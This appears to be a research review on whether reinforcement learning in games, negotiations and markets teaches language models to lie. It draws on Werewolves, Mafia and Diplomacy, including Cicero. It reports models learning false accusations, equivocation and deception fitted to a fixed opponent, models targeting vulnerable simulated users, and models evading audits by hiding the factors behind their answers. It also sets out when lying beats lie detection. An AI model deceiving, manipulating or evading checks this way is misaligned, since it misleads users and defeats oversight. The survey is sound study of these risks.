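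The same preference appeared outside the games, in conversations where an assistant had a reason to hide bad news. Between the imitation stage and step 240, falsification fell from 47% of conversations to 31%, while concealment and equivocation rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful conversations did not change significantly.

The row for known falsehoods leaves out Undercover, a game in which each player describes a secret word and the hidden players hold a different word from the rest. After 180 steps, the hidden players described the majority's word as their own in half of their speeches, so the fall in falsehoods applies only to the other five games. All the counts come from a single training run of one small model. The researchers repeated a lighter version of the training ten times, but the automatic measures they used to compare those runs did not cover lying. They checked 16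 accusations and white lies by hand and agreed with every label.

The honest side became more open under the same reward. In Werewolves, Seers announced what they had learned in 63% of their speeches, up from 35% after imitation, and the villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds instead of 35%. These gains carried over to an opponent that the model had never met, but the hidden side's gains did not:

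| Win rate | After imitation | After 180 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side against Gemma, the training opponent | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Honest side against Qwen3.8-27B, a new opponent | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden side against Gemma | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden side against Qwen3.8-27B | 37.5% | 37.5% |

He and colleagues suggest that the learned deception adapted to Gemma. Gemma never learned from its losses, so any lie that fooled it once could keep working. Training against more varied opponents might produce models that can deceive opponents they haven't trained against. Ye and colleagues found that training against a mixed pool gave a higher average win rate than self-play (53% versus 48%), though they didn't test whether the difference came from better deception.

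More false accusations didn't always bring more wins either. Between steps 180 and 240, accusations of known innocents became more common, but the hidden side's win rate against Gemma fell from 74.4% to 63.9%. Much of this drop had other causes, such as spies in one game failing more often to sabotage missions.

### Scoring the liar and the listener separately

A deceiving team can win more often because its lies improve, because the players who know the truth reveal less of it, or because the listeners get worse at detecting lies. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, separated these effects in Mini-Mafia, a game with one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. At night, the mafioso kills a villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors each speak twice and then vote. The mafioso and the detective have a strong incentive to vote against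 each other, so the remaining villager usually decides the game.

Costa and Vicente model the probability p that the mafioso wins as

ln[p / (1 − p)] = v · (m − d)

Here m measures how well the mafioso deceives, d how well the detective reveals the truth, and v how well the villager tells the two apart. If d exceeds m by 1, the mafioso wins 27% of games when v is 1 and 12% when v is 2. If v is 0, the villager does no better than chance.

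They used 14,000 games to estimate the three scores for ten models, none of which had trained on the game. The formula also predicted results for combinations of models left out of the estimate, with a squared error 77% lower than that of always guessing 50%. A model could be good at one job and poor at another. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini identified the mafioso 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4 managed 50.6%, close to chance. As the detective, GPT-5 Mini nearly always shared its information in the first round, while Llama 3.1 8B went 69.9% of its games without revealing its role.

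The villager has some evidence about who is lying because the mafioso can't copy the detective perfectly. The mafioso doesn't know which of the other two players is the detective, so if he speaks first and claims to have investigated one of them, he may accuse the villager, who will know he is lying.

The score m measures how well a model lies, not how often. Almost every mafioso responded to an accusation by accusing the detective in return, but the winners did it better. Estimating all three scores before and after training would show whether a model had become a better liar or had only faced weaker listeners. Costa and Vicente did not train any models, so their method has not yet been used to make this comparison.

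Models without special training also tend to avoid outright lies in Among Us. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games and found that imposters mostly equivocated. They equivocated more under social pressure, but this rarely helped them win.

### Cicero and Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then reveal their orders simultaneously. No rule makes them keep their promises. Players can rarely advance far without help, but only one can win outright. Allies therefore share interests, but each may gain by betraying the other at the right time.

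Cicero, a program that Meta introduced in 2022, played Diplomacy against people online at a strong human level. One part of it chose moves and another wrote messages. According to Sarkar and colleagues, the first part was trained by reinforcement learning to choose moves without regard to dialogue, and an "intent" connected its strategy to the messages. The intent represented the moves Cicero planned to make and those it proposed for the other player, so its messages were meant to match its current plan.

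Cicero's makers said they had trained it to be largely honest and helpful to the people it spoke to. Peter Park and co-authors disputed this in a survey of AI deception published in 2024. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England at sea, then told England it would help defend the same waters. Park and co-authors count this as premeditated deception. They also describe cases in which Cicero abandoned an ally once the alliance no longer suited it.

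A program that abandons an ally may break a promise that was not a lie when it was made. Even if its messages are tied to its plans, and so are sincere, they can be unreliable because the program can make a new plan next turn. Cicero's assurance to England is harder to excuse, since Cicero had already agreed to the attack.

Cicero's success seems to owe more to strong strategy than to deception. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and co-authors confirmed that Cicero could win most of its games but found that it had not mastered communication and persuasion. They concluded that people were still better than AI at both, and that a true master of the game would keep its words consistent with its actions.

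Cicero is also poor evidence about what training does to honesty. According to Sarkar and colleagues, linking its messages to its moves through intents prevented reinforcement learning from directly controlling the messages. Cicero could learn to choose better moves because they won, but it could not learn in the same way which false statements helped it win.

A later paper, *Should I Trust You?* (2025), uses a reward model from Cicero to flag Diplomacy proposals in which deception is likely. It aims to estimate what the speaker would gain by deceiving the listener and what the listener would lose. Researchers could apply such a test to a model before and after training it to win, but none of the Diplomacy work described here does this.

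### Bargaining and repeated games

In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues trained a language model to divide a set of items through conversation. In some dialogues, the model pretended to want an item that was worthless to it so that it could later give the item up as a concession. The researchers reported seeing this behavior but not how often it occurred. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites that work among several studies in which methods such as self-play with feedback made models more successful negotiators. Such success could come from clearer offers, tougher demands or better lies.

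A model can also adapt by rewriting its own instructions, without any change to its weights. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models compete for a client's contract in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had private information about its own costs and abilities, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only the bidders' messages. An auditor with access to the facts marked false claims. After a session, a bidder could revise its instructions based on the result. With deception allowed, Qwen's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it made more false claims.

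Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their experiment can't establish that. A stable strategy persists as agents keep adapting, and these agents revised their instructions only once. The models had also lied often from the start. In single-turn bidding without permission to deceive, every model made at least one false claim in 84% or more of its sessions.

Models can become more honest as play continues. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tracked three models through ten rounds of six games, including the weakest-link game and the volunteer's dilemma described earlier. In the weakest-link game, the share of commitments broken fell from 72% to 10% for Llama and from 57% to 11% for GPT. This fits the incentives, because a player who puts in less effort than the others lowers everyone's payoff, including its own. In the diner's dilemma, GPT broke at least 90% of its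 commitments throughout. The only rate that rose was GPT's in the volunteer's dilemma, from 10% to between 33% and 38%. According to the paper, these patterns may reflect sensitivity to the prompt instead of strategic learning.

Permission to lie also affects how often agents do what they say. In a game about sustainability, *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents said they would do next with what they did. Their actions differed from their announcements 44% of the time without permission to lie and 65% of the time with it. Most mismatches were threats an agent didn't carry out or attacks on a different target from the one it had named. Permission had little effect on how often agents attacked after promising peace. Some agents may have changed their minds after speaking, so the rates are upper limits on insincere announcements.

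### Does lying rise with training?

Language models can learn to mislead listeners when they are rewarded for it, but the evidence doesn't show a general rise in lying. The one study that counted lies throughout training in hidden-role games found that false accusations increased, false statements of fact decreased, and lying overall changed little.

The further prediction that lying rises more in hidden-role and alliance games than in two-player zero-sum games remains untested. None of these studies trains the same model in both kinds of game and counts its lies. He and colleagues cite several projects that trained language models by self-play in two-player games, including a very simple form of poker, but they cite them for gains in reasoning. Even if those models learned to bluff more at poker, that would not mean they lied more.

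A fair comparison would let the players talk in both games and use listeners that learn. Gemma stayed the same throughout He and colleagues' main run, and lying can benefit a player whose listener is trusting and never learns, even in a two-player zero-sum game. A sharp rise in lying under those conditions would not show that the villagers' shared interests had caused it. The opponents did learn in the Among Us study and in a run where He and colleagues had one model play both teams. Neither experiment produced a count of lies, and the second broke down after about 90 steps, when the model began to produce endless text.

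The researchers would also have to measure more than the number of false sentences. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared several measures of deception with human ratings. The number of falsehoods correlated with those ratings at 0.61, while a measure of how far the listener's beliefs ended up from the truth correlated at 0.79. The paper also uses reinforcement learning over whole conversations to make models less deceptive, so this training method doesn't by itself push models towards lying.

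## Which features of a training environment reward lying

Without an experiment that directly compares training environments, the best way to judge which ones reward lying is to work out what an agent would gain by lying in each.

### What a lie earns

Suppose the listener has two possible actions, and the speaker might lie to make him choose the wrong one. Compared with telling the truth, the lie earns her

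r · g − c

Here r is how much more likely the listener is to choose the wrong action after the lie than after the truth, g is what the speaker gains from that wrong action, and c is the speaker's expected penalty for lying, including any loss of trust.

In the guessing game, an opposed sender who faces a trusting receiver has r = 1 and g = 1. If 60% of receivers are credulous and the rest do the opposite of what she says, she wins 60% of rounds if she lies and 40% if she tells the truth, so r is 0.2. If every receiver ignores her, r is zero. For an aligned sender, g is −1, so she loses as much from a believed lie as the receiver does.

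Judging an environment then takes four steps:

1. Work out whether the listener has a reason to act on what the speaker says.
2. Compare the speaker's reward when the listener is wrong with her reward when he is right.
3. Find out who can discover a lie, and what discovery costs the speaker.
4. Check whether the listeners keep learning while the speaker trains.

### Listeners that learn and listeners that don't

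The fourth step matters because reinforcement learning makes a message more frequent only if it earns more than the alternatives. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent that trains alongside the speaker loses whenever it acts on a lie. It should learn to stop doing so, so r should fall to zero and the reward for lying should disappear. If the opponent is trusting and training never updates it, the same lie can earn the same reward indefinitely.

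This is an inference from theory, and no experiment has directly compared the two cases in language models. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes the related point that agents have no incentive to communicate under pure conflict and an incentive to deceive when motives are mixed. But the first claim holds only if the listener understands the conflict, and a fixed listener may not.

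Some evidence fits this inference. When two networks with opposed targets on a circle learned together, their messages ended up uninformative. A model trained by He and colleagues became better at deceiving the fixed opponent it trained against, but not a new one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users.

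A listener that learns can still be deceived. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026) studies opponents who choose whatever would have worked best against a player's past moves. A deceptive player can lure such an opponent into a bad choice, as a pool shark does by playing badly until there is money on the table.

Suppose the receiver in the guessing game follows the message if the sender has told at least as many truths as lies, and otherwise does the opposite. An opposed sender can start with a lie, which he follows. He now distrusts her, so she tells the truth and he guesses wrong again. The counts are then equal, so she can repeat the two moves and win every round. If she instead announced a fixed mixture of truth and lies and kept to it, she could win only half the rounds. To remove the reward for lying, a receiver has to be hard to predict as well as willing to learn.

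An opponent who ignores every message removes the reward for lying without creating one for honesty, because true and false messages then earn the same. A language model trained against such an opponent might keep whatever habits it had before.

### Eight environments compared

The last column of this table is a prediction from the four steps, not a measurement.

| Environment | Do listeners respond? | Gain from a believed lie | Main penalty | Expected pull towards lying |
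|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum game with chat | Only until they learn not to | A better chance of winning | None | Fades if the opponent learns; strong if it is fixed and trusting |
| Poker | To bets, but not to talk | The pot | Chips lost when an opponent calls | Lasting for bluffs, none for false words |
| Hidden-role game | Yes, if enough speakers are allies | A vote against the wrong player | Exposure and elimination | Strong and lasting for the hidden side |
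| Alliance game | Yes, because players need help | A well-timed betrayal | Lost allies and retaliation | Weak early, strong before decisive moves |
| Bargaining | Partly, because both want a deal | A larger share | No deal | Moderate; stronger if private values never come to light |
| Advice to a fixed, trusting listener | Yes | Approval or a sale | None, unless somebody checks | Strong wherever reward and the listener's interest differ |
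| Debate before a judge | Yes | The verdict | Refutation | Weak if the judge can check evidence, strong if he can't |
| Fully shared reward | Yes | Usually none | The speaker shares the loss | None, except for lies that correct a listener's mistakes |

The exception in the last row arises when the listener gives too little weight to true evidence. A speaker who shares the listener's reward may then exaggerate to lead the listener to the right answer, much as the crewmates in Sarkar and colleagues' study invented sightings of the real imposter.

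*When Agents Lie* found that the same model ranged from perfect honesty to breaking nearly all its commitments, depending on the game, which supports comparing environments. The researchers recorded each model's private plan before its announcement. In the conditions with the most deception, the models had already planned more than 90% of the broken commitments, so most were not changes of mind.

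More lies don't always improve results, even when the incentive to lie is strong. Ying and colleagues ran single-turn contests for a client's contract, in which permission to deceive raised GPT-5's score on their measure of lie density from 0.64 to 0.78 but didn't improve win rates. In the Among Us games that Milkowski analysed, falsification tended to go with worse results for the imposters, but equivocation did not. Training on wins might therefore teach a model to tell a few well-chosen lies or to be evasive, and counting falsehoods could miss the change.

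### Checking messages and fining lies

Suppose somebody checks the messages in the guessing game and catches each lie with probability v. The receiver then learns the truth, and the opposed sender pays a fine F. If he trusts her, an uncaught lie wins her 1, a caught lie costs her F, and the truth earns her nothing. She lies only if

1 − v > v · F, which is the same as v < 1/(1 + F)

With a fine of 1, she lies if the chance of detection is below 50%. With a fine of 4, she lies only if it is below 20%. With no fine, she lies unless detection is certain.

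*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a more general condition that allows for the effort of writing each report. If a successful lie gains V and a caught one loses L, lying stops paying when

v · (V + L) ≥ V + cost of the honest report − cost of the false one

(The paper prints the two costs with their signs reversed, but this version follows from its payoffs.) If V and L are both 1 and an honest report costs 0.2 more to write than a false one, the necessary detection rate rises from 50% to 60%. Making honest reports easier to write can therefore partly replace catching more lies.

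The threshold is the same if the receiver knows that the sender is opposed, but her behaviour below it is different. At equilibrium she lies in a share 1/(2 − v) of rounds, which rises as detection improves. With a fine of 1:

| Chance of detecting a lie | Rounds in which she lies | Rounds the receiver wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 57% | 57% |
| 40% | 63% | 63% |
| Above 50% | 0% | 100% |

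Because the checker catches some lies, messages that pass it are more credible, and the sender can lie more often before the receiver stops trusting her. Above the threshold, even a sender whose interests are completely opposed to the receiver's becomes a reliable source. *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection* reports a similar pattern in a different model, where better detection first increases lying and then reduces it. If improving a weak lie detector leads to more lies, the receiver isn't necessarily worse off.

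### How checks teach evasion

A penalty for false statements does not cover true statements that mislead. A seller who would be fined for inventing a product's strengths can still list its real ones and leave out its fault. The model in He et al. was not explicitly penalized for lying, but it shifted in a similar direction, telling fewer checkable falsehoods and making more insincere accusations.

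Senders can also become vague. In *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (2022), a receiver can pay to inspect a claim, and the sender always wants him to take a high action. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, senders in the highest states make precise, true claims. Senders in the lowest states falsely make the same claims and risk a random inspection. Senders in the middle make vague claims, which the receiver never inspects.

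*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested how auditing affects the reasons that language models give for their answers. If an auditor checks each factor in proportion to the weight a model claims for it, the model can avoid the check by reporting a weight of zero. Across five models and four datasets, proportional auditing led the models to report zero weight for more of the factors that had mattered. The pattern was clearer in the two strongest models when they had more rounds and cumulative feedback. The paper treats these results as evidence of the direction of the effect, not of settled behaviour, and recommends changing the audit rule instead of relying on models not to exploit it.

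Verification can also fail because the listener doesn't know how to use it. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both sellers and customers in a market for expert services. Each customer had a big or a small problem, and only the sellers knew which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved either kind. A seller could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem or by charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one.

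In some markets, customers could verify which treatment they got, and sellers had to charge the matching price. In theory, this doubles the market's total income. Competition should lead sellers to charge 3 and 7, which earns them 1 on either treatment and gives them no reason to choose the wrong one. But the simulated customers looked for low prices and ignored the sellers' margins. Verification often lowered total income, and sellers with no instruction to consider the customer kept cheating. A liability rule that forced sellers to solve every problem worked better in one-round markets. All customers took part, although many sellers still overcharged them.

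### Penalties without access to the truth

Training environments often have no reliable way to detect lies. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace in which four language models wrote product listings and the platform saw only complaints. These were an unreliable sign of lying, because some misled buyers didn't complain and some satisfied buyers did.

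The incentive to invent features was strong because four models acting as buyers usually preferred a listing with invented features to an honest one. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so at least 95% of the time. Under each of six differently worded instructions to be honest, at least 43% of the added features were still false. Only the wording that warned of the reputation penalty substantially reduced fabrication, and only in two of the four models.

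The platform's penalty lowered a seller's reputation, which reduced her sales. Penalizing every complaint punished honest sellers for false ones, and a strong flat penalty left them with 91% of their sales. Yang and colleagues' rule ignored complaints up to a rate slightly above the normal rate of mistakes, and honest sellers kept all their sales. A perfectly calculating seller could lie within that allowance without penalty, but with the basic settings she would mislead only about 2% of buyers. A model that tried this lied too much and lost its reputation.

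The penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. They cut back on false additions only when they got a note after each fall in reputation telling them to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider what might have reduced them. When the note stayed in the models' memory, the share of false additions fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the others.

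Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty rather than obedience, but their evidence is mixed. A generic note at the same moments had no effect, so the wording of the reminder mattered. However, they also report that showing the reminder in every round produced honesty even where lying carried no penalty, which suggests that it works partly as an instruction. None of these models was trained on the penalty. Reinforcement learning would connect false claims to lower sales without a reminder, but it is unclear whether it would teach models to be honest or to disguise their false claims better.

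### Lasting identities

If listeners can recognise a speaker later, a lie reduces their future trust in her, which increases c. But a record of honesty makes them more likely to believe her, which increases r. In Sobel's model of credibility, a speaker whose interests oppose her listeners' may therefore avoid small lies so that they will believe a large one. A training run with a known last round, or with stakes that rise towards the end, would reward that pattern.

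A good record can also reduce scrutiny. Yang and colleagues assumed that buyers question a trusted seller's claims less, so the same lie draws fewer complaints. To compensate, they penalized each excess complaint about 4.6 times as heavily at the highest reputation as at the lowest. They had to assume how quickly scrutiny falls as reputation rises, because the platform can't observe it.

Evidence that lasting identities make language models more honest is weak. In Erlei and Meub's markets, some customers could recognise sellers over 16 rounds and others could not. Recognition raised customers' total earnings from $103 to $184 when sellers had no stated objective, but lowered them from $160 to $55 when sellers were instructed to maximise their own payoff. Customers kept returning to the sellers that cheated them, which gave those sellers no reason to stop. The conditions did make it hard for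 reputation to work, since everybody knew when the game would end and customers couldn't warn one another about a dishonest seller.

Reputations had a clearer effect in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), where five agents played repeated games of Avalon and remembered earlier ones. Players with good reputations joined 46% more teams. But players got new roles each game, and the agents described the same player as "straightforward" on the good side and "subtle" on the evil side. A player's honesty in one role is little evidence of how she will behave in the other, and it may get her onto more teams when her next role rewards deception.

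### The mix of partners

In the guessing game, lies start to work once more than half the speakers are aligned. Adding honest speakers to an environment can therefore create the trust that liars exploit. Adding listeners who learn from their losses should reduce r, but only if the speaker can't tell them apart from credulous listeners.

Suppose 2% of listeners are credulous and a speaker gains 1 from lying to each of them. If she can't recognise them, lying benefits her only if it loses her less than about 0.02 with each of the other listeners. If she can, she can lie to them alone and benefit however much she would lose by lying to the rest. Williams and Carroll found that when only 2% of simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, their models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with the others. An average over all users would hardly show such behaviour,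 so testers need to look at each kind of listener separately.

Partners may also disagree about what an announcement means. *When Agents Lie* had models from different developers play together and found that some treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk. The resulting payoff differences appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A model trained with partners who keep their word could be easy to exploit elsewhere. If it learned to exploit those partners, it might keep doing so.

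### Sharing the reward

A designer can also reduce g by giving the sender part of the receiver's reward. Suppose their interests are opposed, and the sender's reward puts weight s on the receiver's payoff and 1 − s on her own. A believed lie earns her 1 − s and a believed truth earns her s, so she gains by lying only if s is below one half. Sharing with s below one half still helps if someone checks messages. With a fine of 1, the detection rate needed to deter her falls from one half to one third when s rises from zero to a quarter.

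The effect is gradual when the adviser wants an action only slightly different from the one the receiver prefers. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the same weighting shrinks her bias from b to (1 − s)b, where s is the weight she puts on the receiver's payoff. With a bias of 0.1, she can credibly distinguish two intervals. This rises to three if half her weight is on the receiver's payoff, and to seven if 90% is.

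Changing the objective had the largest effect in Erlei and Meub's simulations. Sellers told only to maximise the total payoff of seller and customer rarely cheated, but they charged too little and lost an average of $60 over 16 rounds. Sellers told to care only about fairness rarely gave too little treatment but often gave too much. Because these objectives were given in prompts, the result shows that GPT-5.1 can follow a shared objective, not that training on a shared reward would instil one.

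Another drawback of shared rewards is that they discourage lying only between the people who share them. Two debaters who split a prize would have no reason to expose each other's errors to the judge, and werewolves already share a reward with one another but still gain by deceiving the villagers.

### Committing to a disclosure rule

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish soft commitments, which change an action's payoff, from hard commitments, which remove the action as an option. A fine for lying is a soft commitment, while a channel that can carry only genuine evidence, like the pixels in the debate experiment, is a hard one. A speaker bound to reveal everything can't mislead anyone, but the outcome is different if she chooses the rule that binds her.

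*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge wants the right verdict. Both initially think there is a 30% chance the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must by law report the full result honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor chose to investigate.

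If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If she runs a perfect test, he convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. Her best choice is a test that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for a conviction in the model, so the judge convicts 60 people.

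The judge reaches the wrong verdict 30 times in 100, as often as if he had acquitted everybody. The prosecutor never makes a false report, and the judge understands what she is doing. Aumann and Maschler found the same method for an informed player in a repeated game. It requires commitment, because a prosecutor who could say anything after seeing the evidence would always claim guilt, and the judge would ignore her.

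A speaker who can commit to a rule for what she reveals may also choose full honesty. The adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model would reveal every state if she could bind herself to do so. As in Aumann and Maschler's theorem, how much a sender should reveal depends on how her payoff changes with the receiver's beliefs. A trained model whose users have learned its fixed habits is in a similar position to a committed sender, so whether training makes it open or selective should depend on how its reward changes with its users' beliefs.

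Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, add a lie detector but no fine. The sender commits in advance to how often she will lie in each state. With the prosecutor's numbers, she calls every guilty defendant guilty and adjusts how often she says the same of an innocent one:

| Chance of detecting a lie | Innocent people she calls guilty | Innocent people whom the judge convicts | Total convictions |
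|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 43% | 60% |
| 25% | 57% | 43% | 60% |
| 50% | 86% | 43% | 60% |
| 57% | 100% | 43% | 60% |

Until the detector catches four lies in seven, the prosecutor offsets every improvement in detection by lying more. Beyond that point, the judge benefits. When the detector catches 75% of lies, he convicts 50 defendants in 100 and is right about 80 of them instead of 70. The prosecutor now also calls some guilty defendants innocent. If the detector exposes such a lie, the judge is certain of guilt, and the possibility of these lies makes him suspicious even when she truthfully calls a defendant innocent.

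Better detection can even leave the receiver worse off if the sender might not keep to her rule. Min and Ederer contrast their result with a cheap-talk model by Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas, in which detection does reduce lying. A detector's effect therefore depends on the game, so a designer can't assume a better one will make speakers more honest.

People may be easier to restrain than the theory suggests. Samad, an economist at Utah State University, found in a persuasion experiment that senders did not lie more when a fact-checker was present. He attributes this to a dislike of lying. A model trained only to persuade would not have that dislike unless it came from earlier training, so a detector that works on people could fail on the model.
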